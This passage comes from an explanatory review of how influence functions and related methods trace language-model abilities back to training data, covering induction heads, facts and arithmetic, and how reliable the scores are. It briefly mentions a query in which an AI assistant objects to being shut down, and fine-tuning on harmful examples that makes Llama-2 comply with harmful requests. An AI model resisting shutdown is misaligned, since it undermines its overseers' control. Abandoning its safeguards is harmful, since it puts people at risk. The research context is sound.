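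where $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The curve stays flat, climbs and levels off, and a distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. The broad distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between mammals and birds, so the network learns it first.

At first, training on "dog" helps the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. As the network begins to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" starts to make "sparrow" harder to learn, because a network that still partly confuses the two groups will apply what it learns about fur to the sparrow. The harm peaks while the network is learning this distinction. "Dog" also first helps and then harms "cat", but the harm comes later, when the network learns to tell dogs from cats.

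Retraining without "dog" produced the same rises and falls. The researchers also removed "dog" for only 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data, starting at different times. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed the learning of "cat" most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped most. This is direct evidence that an example's effect depends on when the network sees it. The close agreement between the influence curves and retraining is less impressive, because the researchers tried many sampler settings and showed the ones that agreed best.

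For Pythia-14M, the researchers sorted tokens by their role in a text and averaged the influence between roles at a series of checkpoints. Induction tokens are those that complete a pair of tokens that has already appeared. Their influence on one another began to strengthen at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then weakened. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere with each other.

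On the induction curve, the influence starts to strengthen well before induction heads form and peaks long afterward, after about 63 billion tokens. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) dates the heads' emergence to between 2 and 5 billion tokens, which in Pythia is roughly steps 1,000 to 2,400. Many kinds of learning could affect how well a model predicts repeated pairs in natural text, so the curve probably reflects more than one mechanism.

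A second experiment isolated copying better. The researchers trained another Pythia-14M model and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so only the skill of copying could connect them. Influence between the second halves rose suddenly as induction heads formed, while influence involving the first halves hardly changed. The heads' induction score began to rise slightly before the influence did, so the influence curve didn't give advance warning of the transition.

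### Emphasising repeated patterns at different times

To test whether timing matters for induction heads, the same group trained a model with 3 million parameters at least five times, for 15,000 steps each. In each run, they multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for a single window of 500 steps. Every run used the same starting point and data order, so the experiment could not measure chance variation, which would have required many seeds.

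| Start of the window | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed them or stopped stable heads from forming |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in when they formed |
| Step 4,000 or 5,000 | Made them form sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

Without any extra emphasis, the heads formed at about step 7,000. Part of this pattern could arise because thousands of ordinary steps would weaken the effect of early emphasis before the heads formed. But that alone would make the runs with early emphasis look like the ordinary run, and they did worse. The researchers attribute this to the model not yet being ready to use the patterns. The influence measured in the ordinary run fits this explanation, since it was less favourable in the early windows and was improving rapidly in the later ones.

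Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead changed the weight of selected tokens throughout training. They also used a model with 3 million parameters, and selected the tokens with the strongest measured connection to its induction heads. Doubling or quadrupling the weight of these tokens made the heads form sooner, and dropping them from the loss almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Each result held across four runs.

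Extra weight from the first step therefore did not hinder the heads when it continued while they formed. The delay in the timed experiment may come from adding extra weight early and then removing it, or from chance variation between single runs. The evidence that extra weight near the transition works is stronger than the evidence that early extra weight does harm.

### Progress towards the final weights

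These experiments follow one skill. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoided choosing a query at all. They measured how much closer each training step brought the weights to their final values $\theta^*$. If a step moves the weights from $\theta_t$ by $\Delta_t$, its contribution is

$$\lVert\theta^*-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\,\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2$$

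A training step's contribution is the amount by which it reduces the squared distance between the model's current weights and its final weights. For example, if a model has two weights, now at (0, 0), that will finish at (10, 0), a step to (1, 0) contributes 100 − 81 = 19. A step to (0, 1) contributes −1, and a step to (−1, 0) contributes −21. Nishida and colleagues divided each step's contribution among the texts in its batch and applied the measure to 18 training runs. Six were Pythia models of different sizes, and the other 12 were PolyPythias, which repeat two of those sizes with different starting weights or data orders.

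In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Less than about 1 per cent of texts moved the model away from its final weights during most of the first 70,000 steps, but 8 to 10 per cent did so near the end. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth of texts accounted for about 25 per cent of the normalised contribution and the easiest fifth for about 15 per cent. The shares were nearly equal early and late in training.

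In models of 410 million parameters and above, science and computing texts were common among the lowest contributors in the first half of training, and literature replaced them later. In the two smallest models, science and computing texts became more common among the lowest contributors towards the end. The highest contributors followed no single pattern across model sizes.

These results depend on the choice of end point. Measuring progress towards step 140,000 instead of step 143,000 left the ranking of texts almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997, but using step 30,000 gave a correlation of −0.55. Four of the five intervals in the comparison came after step 30,000, when moving towards that end point meant returning to an earlier state of the model, which helps explain the negative correlation.

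The main limitation for studying few-shot ability is that the method measures distance between weights rather than behaviour. A text could build an induction head that the model later replaces, and this measure might count the text as a detour. The method is also least accurate early in training. In a check on the 70-million-parameter model, the estimates' correlation with exact values was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads are forming, and 0.95 after step 100,000.

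### Adding scores across checkpoints

One way to handle changing influence is to score a text at several checkpoints and add the scores, as TracIn does. But the scores can cancel if the text helps at one stage and hurts at another. Suppose text D lowers a query's loss by 0.4 nats at an early checkpoint and raises it by 0.4 nats at a late one, while text E has no effect at either. Both get a total of zero, although D may have been important in building the ability.

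The total is valid if the model trained on D at both points and the question is about the net effect. If the model trained on D only once, the total has to be interpreted as a sum of hypothetical effects, as Garima and colleagues suggest, and the zero for D combines an effect that happened with one that didn't. Keeping the scores separate avoids this problem and takes no extra computation. Nobody has shown how often scores cancel this way for few-shot prompts, but the changes of sign in the toy network and among Pythia's brackets make it a realistic concern.

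### Which text helps and when it helps

Texts with a high influence on induction heads are spread evenly through the training data, although the heads' abrupt formation might suggest a cluster of useful texts just before it. This can be true even if the model can use such texts only at certain times. Repetitive code and tables appear in every part of a shuffled corpus, but how much the model can learn from them changes during training.

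The replacement test by Chen, Luo and Pan, in which influential texts from different periods were interchangeable, fits this account. It varied which texts the model read at a fixed point in training, whereas the timed experiment emphasised the same kind of token at different points. Neither result implies the other, and a full explanation of how a text helped requires both.

Chen, Luo and Pan examined only the training steps around when the heads formed, so their results don't show that the same texts would have been as useful 50,000 steps later.

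Repeating the OPT search at earlier checkpoints would therefore be worthwhile, but the results could be harder to interpret. A model that can't yet answer few-shot prompts still has a loss on them, and the gradient of that loss may mostly reflect simpler patterns, such as which words can serve as labels. The best matches could then be documents that teach those patterns rather than few-shot learning. Comparing each prompt with a version whose examples have shuffled labels would help separate the two, because both versions contain the same words but only the original pairs each input with its correct label.

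## How influence is spread for facts and for arithmetic reasoning

Two studies of large models, from 2023 and 2024, examined how influence is spread over training texts when a model states a fact or does simple mathematics. Neither traced few-shot prompts, so their results apply to few-shot ability only by analogy, but they show the difference between answers that depend on texts containing the answer and those that depend on texts demonstrating a method. Both used EK-FAC and counted only feed-forward weights, so they leave out any effect of the texts on the attention heads.

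### Heavy-tailed influence in models of up to 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues scored the influence of 512-token pretraining texts on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In 2023, these were by far the largest language models to which anyone had applied influence functions, but they were much smaller than that year's leading models. The queries included simple facts, word problems, computer code and conversations in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down.

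For most queries, the 500 highest scores among 5 million texts followed a power law. The number of texts with an influence above $x$ falls roughly in proportion to

$$x^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

where the exponent $\alpha$ varies by query. For the shutdown conversation it was 2.28, so about 41 per cent as many texts remain each time the threshold doubles. Very influential texts are therefore rare but not negligible. An exponent below 3 also gives the fitted distribution an infinite variance, which means that a total can depend heavily on whether a few exceptional texts happen to be in the sample.

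In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of texts accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it ignores negative scores. They suspect it understates the concentration, since random noise adds to the positive total.

No single text had much influence, however. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1 nat, making it 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no text scored above 1 for any of the eight queries plotted for the largest model. The completions contained far more than 1 nat of information, so the model must have learned to produce them by training on many texts.

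A low score doesn't always mean that a model has generalised. The researchers also traced six famous passages that the models could reproduce from memory, and the top 100 texts for each contained nearly the same words as the passage. Yet the highest-ranked text for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009 in the largest model, probably because the model had already memorised the line.

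### More abstract matches in larger models

In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential texts for the shutdown conversation shared short strings with it, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or no connection in meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text described a man close to death in a desert.

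The most influential texts for mathematics and code changed in a similar way with model size. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the smaller model's top texts was a legal argument about the clips that secure a lift, while the larger model's included a trigonometry solution and a worked calculation of how many friends people have on average. But for simple facts, even the smallest model's top texts often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

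The researchers picked these examples by hand and skipped texts whose influence came from only a few tokens. For the clips problem, they skipped five of the smaller model's texts that just repeated words such as "add". They say it is unclear whether such texts reflect errors in the method or real influence. Repetitive text helps build induction heads, so some of the skipped texts may have really influenced the model.

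Grosse and colleagues ran a test that depends less on judgement. They took the ten most influential English texts for each of two queries and scored them again with the queries translated into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew as the models got larger. This suggests that larger models share more of what they learn between languages, although two queries are a small sample.

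If few-shot ability follows the same pattern, the texts that support it in OPT-6.7B or a 14-million-parameter Pythia model may be a poor guide to those that support it in a much larger model. The texts that support it in the smaller models could match a prompt in superficial ways that matter less in larger ones.

### The effect of reversing key phrases

The most influential texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, the researchers wrote texts about an invented country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. In the query, the office came in the prompt and the name was the completion.

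Rewording a text hardly changed its influence if the name still came after the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply. Deleting the office from the reversed text made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name, not its link to the office. Order had the same effect in translation. A text of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

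Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents recent text in its lower layers but forms detailed predictions in its upper layers, so learning about a name in one position doesn't update how the model handles it in the other. They add that full training might generalise across word order in ways that influence functions can't detect.

A few-shot prompt also always puts each input before its label. A glossary that gives each definition before its term might therefore score well for a classification prompt, while one in the usual order might score badly. Nobody appears to have tested this.

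### Answers and methods in Command R's training data

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared facts with reasoning directly in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored the same 5 million documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each document had 512 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 billion.

Each model answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were about facts such as the tallest mountain in the world or the year a library opened. The reasoning questions covered the slope of a line through two points for both models, two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model, and linear equations for the larger one. The prompts included an instruction to think step by step but no solved examples. The query was the whole written answer, including the steps.

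The researchers looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 per cent. They flagged candidates using keywords and a separate, larger language model, then checked them by hand. They found the answers to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 per cent for the larger of the two models studied, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times by combining steps from separate documents, and never for the larger one.

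This contrast is informative only if the sample contained the answers to the reasoning questions. When Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the sample, they found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. They found only three such results for the slope and equation questions combined. The evidence that the models did not rely on available answers is therefore good for arithmetic but weak for the other two tasks.

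Text that explains how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code, ranked highly for slope questions. The top 100 documents included such text for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The same documents kept recurring, and with the larger model, eight of them accounted for 51 appearances. One influential document contained a JavaScript function that finds the line through any two points, which is relevant to every slope question, whereas a page about Mount Everest is relevant to very few factual questions.

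To measure this carry-over across all 5 million documents, the researchers correlated the scores for every pair of questions. Scores were usually positively correlated between questions of the same reasoning type, most strongly for slope questions with the larger model. They were almost uncorrelated for most pairs of factual questions and most pairs of reasoning questions of different types. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, but not with linear equations.

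Similar wording could also produce such correlations. The researchers repeated the experiment with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no step-by-step work, and mostly found no correlation. They still attribute some of the original correlation to the way the models set out their steps. Few-shot prompts also share a layout, which could produce correlations in the same way.

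### Influence per nat of information

Ruis and colleagues also compared how much individual documents mattered. Raw scores would be misleading here, because a long answer has more log-probability to gain than a short one. They therefore divided each score by the information content of the answer:

$$\text{influence per nat} = \frac{\text{influence of the document on the answer}}{-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}$$

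Influence per nat is the increase in the answer's log-probability due to a document, divided by the model's total loss on the answer. If a document raises the log-probability by 0.1, its influence is 0.05 per nat when the loss is 2 nats and 0.005 per nat when the loss is 20 nats.

By this measure, documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, and the difference was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model. Influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. The researchers infer that whether the sample includes a highly influential document depends more on chance for facts than for reasoning.

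Only the comparison of amounts of influence depends on this normalisation, because dividing all of a question's scores by the same number changes neither the ranking of its documents nor the correlation with another question's scores. The normalisation treats every nat of information equally, but some of the information in a reasoning answer concerns wording, such as whether to begin with "First, let's evaluate", rather than the calculation. If thousands of documents each contribute a little to the model's use of such phrases, reasoning could appear to depend weakly on individual documents for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

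In the larger model, the top documents held a slightly bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which complicates the idea that influence is concentrated for facts and spread out for reasoning. The following invented figures show how the share can be bigger for reasoning even if each document matters less.

| | Factual answer | Reasoning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer (nats) | 4 | 20 |
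| Total positive influence | 8 | 16 |
| Total influence per nat | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Share held by the top 1 per cent | 20% | 30% |
| Influence per nat of the top 1 per cent | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The reasoning answer has a larger raw total influence, and that influence is more concentrated, but its top documents contribute less per nat. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents that state it. They also warn that the difference in concentration may be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

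The clearest difference between facts and arithmetic reasoning is that documents that influence the answer to one factual question rarely influence the answer to another, while documents that influence the answer to one slope question tend to influence the answers to the rest.

### Limits of the Command R study

The most important limitation is that the researchers scored only a sample of the pretraining data. Reasoning might depend on very influential documents so rare that the sample missed them. If so, the opposite of their conclusion would be true. They think this is unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant, the correlations were strong and the control questions gave different results. It would also be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

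The study also calculated the documents' gradients with the base models but took the answers from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, and it ignored the fine-tuning data. It tested reasoning on only three simple mathematical tasks. Code and question-and-answer sites were heavily overrepresented among the documents that helped reasoning most, but also among those that hurt it most, so the study doesn't show that adding code would improve reasoning overall.

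### Other evidence on knowledge and reasoning

In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast by counting phrases. They matched phrases in a question with related phrases in its answer, then counted how often each pair occurred in the same pretraining document. If a question phrase occurs in 1,000 documents and the answer phrase occurs in 200 of those, the pair gets a value of 0.2. They then measured how closely these values tracked the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the answers.

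The rank correlation was above 0.35 for trivia questions in the larger models. It was weaker for questions that needed reasoning and not significant for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Measured by gradient scores summed over checkpoints, documents also had more influence on trivia than on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the least influence on translation.

The mathematics result is weak evidence about how models reason, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Matlin and colleagues cite this study as an example of the contrast between knowledge and reasoning, but caution that accuracy near chance limits what attribution can show. Ruis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks their models could do.

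Sindlinger and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption that models learn facts mainly from texts that state them. They trained a GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing sentences that mentioned both entities of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was too common. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus was 20.5 per cent with the full data and only 3.2 points lower with the sentences removed.

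Only 19 per cent of the ten most influential sentences for each fact that the second model failed to learn named both entities, while 66 per cent named just one. A model may get some facts right by learning which answers are common, so a sentence that mentions only Paris can help. But the scoring method also favoured very short sentences, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which may have inflated the 66 per cent figure.

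Grammar depended more on identifiable texts. When the researchers removed all the sentences they could find with a given construction, models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more fell to about chance or below on three of the four constructions tested. A general skill can therefore depend on a recognisable group of texts even if no single text matters much. The Command R study did find a contrast between facts and methods, but it isn't a general rule that knowledge comes from a few texts and skill from many.

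Two studies from 2026 support the importance of methods, though neither traces pretraining data. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that models generally gained more from being given solution plans and checking strategies than from definitions and theorems. These models were already trained, so the result doesn't show how they learned to reason.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorted lists, before ordinary pretraining. This output made up 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the data and improved later learning of language, code and mathematics.

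One of their smaller tests is closer to few-shot learning. The model sees 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall which symbol was paired with a given one, much as it might look up a label in its prompt. Training first on balanced brackets raised a small model's accuracy from 10 to 98 per cent. Shuffling the training sequences removed the benefits across their tests, so the order of the symbols mattered as well as which ones occurred. Training on text with no subject matter can evidently build a skill that works on different material, although the model also trained on the recall task itself.

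### Where few-shot ability fits

The transfer tests in OPT can be roughly compared with these cases. Text that Han and colleagues selected for one task beat random text on a different task by more than one standard deviation in 16 of 30 combinations. Text selected for sorting news helped considerably with judging film reviews, whereas it should have helped little if few-shot ability behaved like factual recall.

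How few-shot ability compares with arithmetic depends on what counts as the same method. If all six tasks share one method, using solved examples, then influence carried over between tasks in OPT less consistently than it did between slope questions. If each task counts as a separate method, influence carried over further than in the Command R models, where it mostly didn't carry over between types of problem. Either way, few-shot ability falls between facts and the most consistent case of arithmetic, and probably closer to arithmetic.

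This placement is tentative because choosing the best number of rounds could account for many of the 16 successes. Han and colleagues also measured accuracy after training on a small selected set, whereas Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all their documents. Correlating the scores that OPT's 2.5 million instances received for each of the six tasks would give a fairer comparison.

Research on induction heads is consistent with the transfer tests. Like the slope documents, the texts that influence those heads seem to matter because of a pattern that many of them share.

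## How reliable the scores are on large models and corpora

Most searches for the texts behind few-shot ability have covered only a small sample of the pretraining data, so their reliability also depends on whether the ability relies on a handful of texts or thousands.

### How much of the corpus each search covered

| Study | Weights in the largest model | Texts scored | Tokens scored | Share of the training data |
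|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 6.7 billion | 2.5 million | 5 billion | About 3% |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | 5 million | 2.5 billion | A small sample |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million | 2.5 billion | A small sample |
| Chen, Luo and Pan | 160 million | Up to 1.2 million | Up to 2.5 billion | Under 1%, but every text from the period studied |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million | 160 billion | All of it |

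Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search a whole corpus for 5,415 factual queries, without filtering the texts first. They note that earlier studies of models with billions of parameters had each traced fewer than 100 outputs and searched only small parts of the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains $K$ texts that are crucial to an ability, and a study scores a random fraction $f$ of the corpus. The probability that the study sees none of them is

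$$(1-f)^K$$

A 3 per cent sample has a 74 per cent chance of missing every crucial text if there are 10 of them, and a 5 per cent chance if there are 100. If there are 1,000, the sample will contain about 30, and the chance of missing them all is negligible. These figures assume that the texts are scattered independently through the corpus. If all 10 come from one website and the sample consists of large blocks of the corpus, the chance of missing them is higher.

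A study has to score about 26 per cent of the corpus to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of ten crucial texts. For OPT that would be about 47 billion tokens, which would take roughly nine weeks per task on the processors Han and colleagues used.

A sample can contain many useful texts and still miss the most useful ones. For the shutdown conversation that Grosse and colleagues traced, the number of texts with influence above $x$ fell roughly in proportion to $x^{-1.28}$. If the same pattern held beyond the texts they scored, the most influential text in a corpus 33 times as large would have about 15 times the influence of the top text in the sample. Nobody has measured how quickly influence falls off for few-shot prompts, so it's unclear whether the OPT search missed texts far more influential than those it found.

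The OPT sample is enough to describe common kinds of supportive text, such as text with an even spread of tokens. It can't rule out that few-shot ability also depends on a few rare documents.

### Accuracy in larger searches

Covering the whole corpus creates another problem, because there are far more irrelevant texts that could outrank the relevant ones. Researchers often measure this with facts, since they can check whether a retrieved text states the fact. If $r_q$ is the rank of the first such text for query $q$, the mean reciprocal rank over a set of queries $Q$ is

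$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

A method that always puts a correct text first scores 1, and one that always puts it tenth scores 0.1.

When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with 300 distractors (wrong candidates) per query, as earlier studies had done, it scored 0.401. When they used it to search 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, its score fell to 0.001, which is equivalent to always ranking the first correct sentence 1,000th.

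TRAK's results could fall this much even if it were just as good at comparing one sentence with another, because a larger search includes more wrong sentences. If each wrong sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of outscoring the right one, an average of 0.3 will rank above it among 300 distractors, but about 19,600 will among 19.6 million sentences, which makes the search useless.

Other gradient scores did better in the same search. The plain dot product scored 0.064, plain cosine similarity 0.266, and TrackStar 0.365. Chang and colleagues identify plain cosine similarity as the method of Han and colleagues, so the OPT search used a score that still works among millions of candidates, at least for facts, though the corrections it lacked would have helped.

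Chang and colleagues attribute most of TRAK's failure to two features. TRAK doesn't scale gradients to unit length, and it replaces the ordinary loss with a margin function, which it corrects once per text instead of once per token. They found that ordinary loss gradients worked best, but log-odds gradients did much better on Yu and colleagues' benchmark of invented facts, so the best choice of loss is unsettled.

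### The tail-patch test

A text that states a fact may not be the text that taught it to the model. To measure the effect on the model directly, Chang and colleagues devised the tail-patch test:

1. They start from the finished model and keep its pretraining settings.
2. They train it for one step on a single retrieved text.
3. They measure how much the probability of the target answer changes.
4. They repeat this for each of the ten highest-ranked texts and average the changes over all the queries.

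The table compares TrackStar with BM25 (a standard keyword search) and Gecko (a model that compares the meanings of texts). The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens. The cosine row includes the correction for second moments.

| Method | MRR, Wikipedia sentences | Tail-patch, Wikipedia sentences | MRR, all of C4 | Tail-patch, all of C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
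| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's texts raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as training on those found by keyword search. Even training on the sentences that the dataset lists as stating each fact raised it by only 0.52 per cent, less than training on the texts TrackStar selected from the same set.

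The C4 results depend on an automatic judge of whether a passage states a fact. A manual check found that the judge was wrong about 13 per cent of the passages it accepted and 11 per cent of those it rejected. These errors are too small to explain the gap between keyword search and TrackStar.

The tail-patch test favours gradient methods because it measures the effect of one training step on the finished model, which is almost exactly what a gradient score estimates. It shows that the estimate still holds after compression and the other approximations, but not that the model learned the fact from the retrieved texts. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early, so the texts that state them have small gradients by the end of training.

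Some of TrackStar's results were noise. For a question about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top text was an advertisement for a gaming podcast. When asked which language the word "Présent" belongs to, the model wrongly answered "English", and one of the top texts repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. Chang and colleagues suggest that a passage can score highly by repeating slightly relevant statements. This would be especially confusing in a search for the sources of few-shot ability, because repetitive text also helps induction heads form.

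Mean reciprocal rank has no obvious counterpart for few-shot ability, because no passage expresses that ability the way a sentence expresses a fact. The tail-patch test does have a counterpart in the continued-pretraining test on OPT, which used the same idea with up to 125 updates instead of one.

### Influence scores and retraining

A stricter test is to remove texts, retrain the model and compare the actual effect with the one predicted by the scores. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran this test on networks small enough for the Hessian to be calculated exactly. For a tiny network that classifies irises, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. Increasing the network's width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82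 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Because the Hessian was exact, approximation error in the Hessian can't explain these failures.

Their standard of comparison, retraining that continued from the trained weights, was itself imperfect. On ImageNet, a large image collection, they found that even the measured effects of removing an image were noisy. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to these experiments and examined how influence functions are validated. They consider the proposed reason for the fragility unclear.

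The best-supported explanation for why influence functions disagree with retraining comes from Bae and colleagues, who showed that they approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They divided the disagreement into five parts. Three arise from the difference between the PBRF and retraining: the formula starts from the trained weights instead of the initial ones, damping keeps the weights nearby, and the original training stopped before reaching a minimum. The other two are errors in approximating the PBRF, from treating the response as linear and from solving the equations approximately. In most networks, these errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts.

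For the image classifier AlexNet, influence scores had a correlation of −0.16 with the results of retraining from the original starting weights, 0.51 with the results of retraining from the trained weights, and 0.99 with the PBRF. The experiments deleted only 20 examples per model, so −0.16 is indistinguishable from zero, but 0.99 is clearly higher than the other two.

Asking where an ability came from means asking what a different training run would have produced, and the scores did worst on that comparison.

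### Finding known examples in fine-tuning data

Many evaluations avoid retraining by planting training examples that should affect the model's behaviour and checking whether a method finds them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. Fine-tuning on 20 harmful examples made Llama-2 comply with 91 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 0.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible.

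The researchers then measured how often each method's top-ranked example was harmful. The table gives the results for Llama-2. LiSSA and DataInf approximate influence functions, and the last method in the table compares the model's internal representations of two texts without using gradients.

| Method | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
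| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Similar representations | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

When 8 per cent of the examples are harmful, a random pick succeeds 8 per cent of the time. Results of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent are so far below chance that the scores must have consistently ranked harmless examples above harmful ones. In one printed case, the dot product and LiSSA both traced instructions for insider trading to a simple explanation of linear regression. A few harmless examples with large gradients could produce this pattern.

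Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a large change in the weights needn't produce a large change in behaviour. They didn't test EK-FAC. The gradient methods did well on some other tasks, such as arithmetic problems, where the top-ranked example for Llama-2 came from the right category at least 98 per cent of the time. The effect of rarity is still worrying, because the texts behind an ability could make up far less than 8 per cent of a pretraining corpus.

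*DATE-LM*, the 2025 benchmark in which gradient matching barely beat random selection of pretraining text, also has tests with planted examples. In its toxicity test, methods must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless examples include polite refusals of toxic requests, which look like unsafe examples but have the opposite effect. Jiao and colleagues report that attribution methods did substantially worse on this version. In the test on facts, they reworded the texts so that methods couldn't succeed by matching words.

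No attribution method did best on every *DATE-LM* task, and simple alternatives, such as using a language model as a classifier, sometimes did as well or better. The ranking of methods could also change with a task's design. So a score's success at tracing facts is weak evidence that it can trace few-shot ability, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing one text usually changes a model so little that the effect is hard to measure. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses large random subsets instead. Researchers draw subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, train models on each and measure their performance $f(q; S_m)$ on a query. They predict that performance by adding the scores $\tau(z,q)$ of the texts in the subset, and then calculate the rank correlation:

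$$\text{LDS}(q) = \rho_m\Big(f(q;S_m),\ \sum_{z\in S_m}\tau(z,q)\Big)$$

A perfect ranking of the subsets gives 1, and an uninformative one gives about 0.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on each of 100 subsets, each containing half of a Wikipedia corpus. Their method, also called LoRIF, compresses gradients further than TrackStar does, so researchers can keep more detail in the same storage space.

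| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 |
| LoRIF | 0.343 |
| TrackStar | 0.262 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 |
| Similar representations | 0.010 |

If both quantities are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.39 means that the method would put two random subsets in the right order about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Comparing representations was almost useless here, although the same kind of method was nearly perfect at finding harmful examples in the fine-tuning tests. The models and data differ, but the contrast shows that a method can find texts that resemble a query without being able to predict the effect of training on them. It's therefore unsafe to judge a method by whether its top results look right.

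Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the retrained models, because no score based on the data can predict how two runs on the same data will differ. If the noise in a single run has variance $N$, the real differences between subsets have variance $S$, and each measurement averages $k$ runs, the highest correlation that a perfect method could reach is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/k}}$$

For example, if the noise variance is four times the real variance, the limit is 0.45 with one run per subset, 0.75 with five runs and 0.96 with 50.

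In one LoRIF experiment, Li and colleagues reduced this noise by repeating each training run with 50 random seeds. They trained models on a set of 1,024 texts and on 50 versions of that set, each missing a different text, for a total of 2,550 runs. They also averaged the scores over the 50 models trained on the full set. LoRIF's correlation with the measured effects was still only 0.40. Seed noise may explain some of the remaining disagreement, because the effect of one text is so small, but probably not all of it.

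Scores this imprecise can still be useful for large groups of texts. Removing the 1 per cent of texts that LoRIF ranked highest for a query raised the model's perplexity on that query by 2.9 on average, while removing the lowest 1 per cent reduced it by 0.7. Both removals changed the number of training steps by the same amount, so the difference must come from which texts were removed. The test used only ten queries, but it fits the continued-pretraining tests, where a selected set can be useful as a whole even if many of its texts were selected by mistake.

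### Attribution at 70 billion weights

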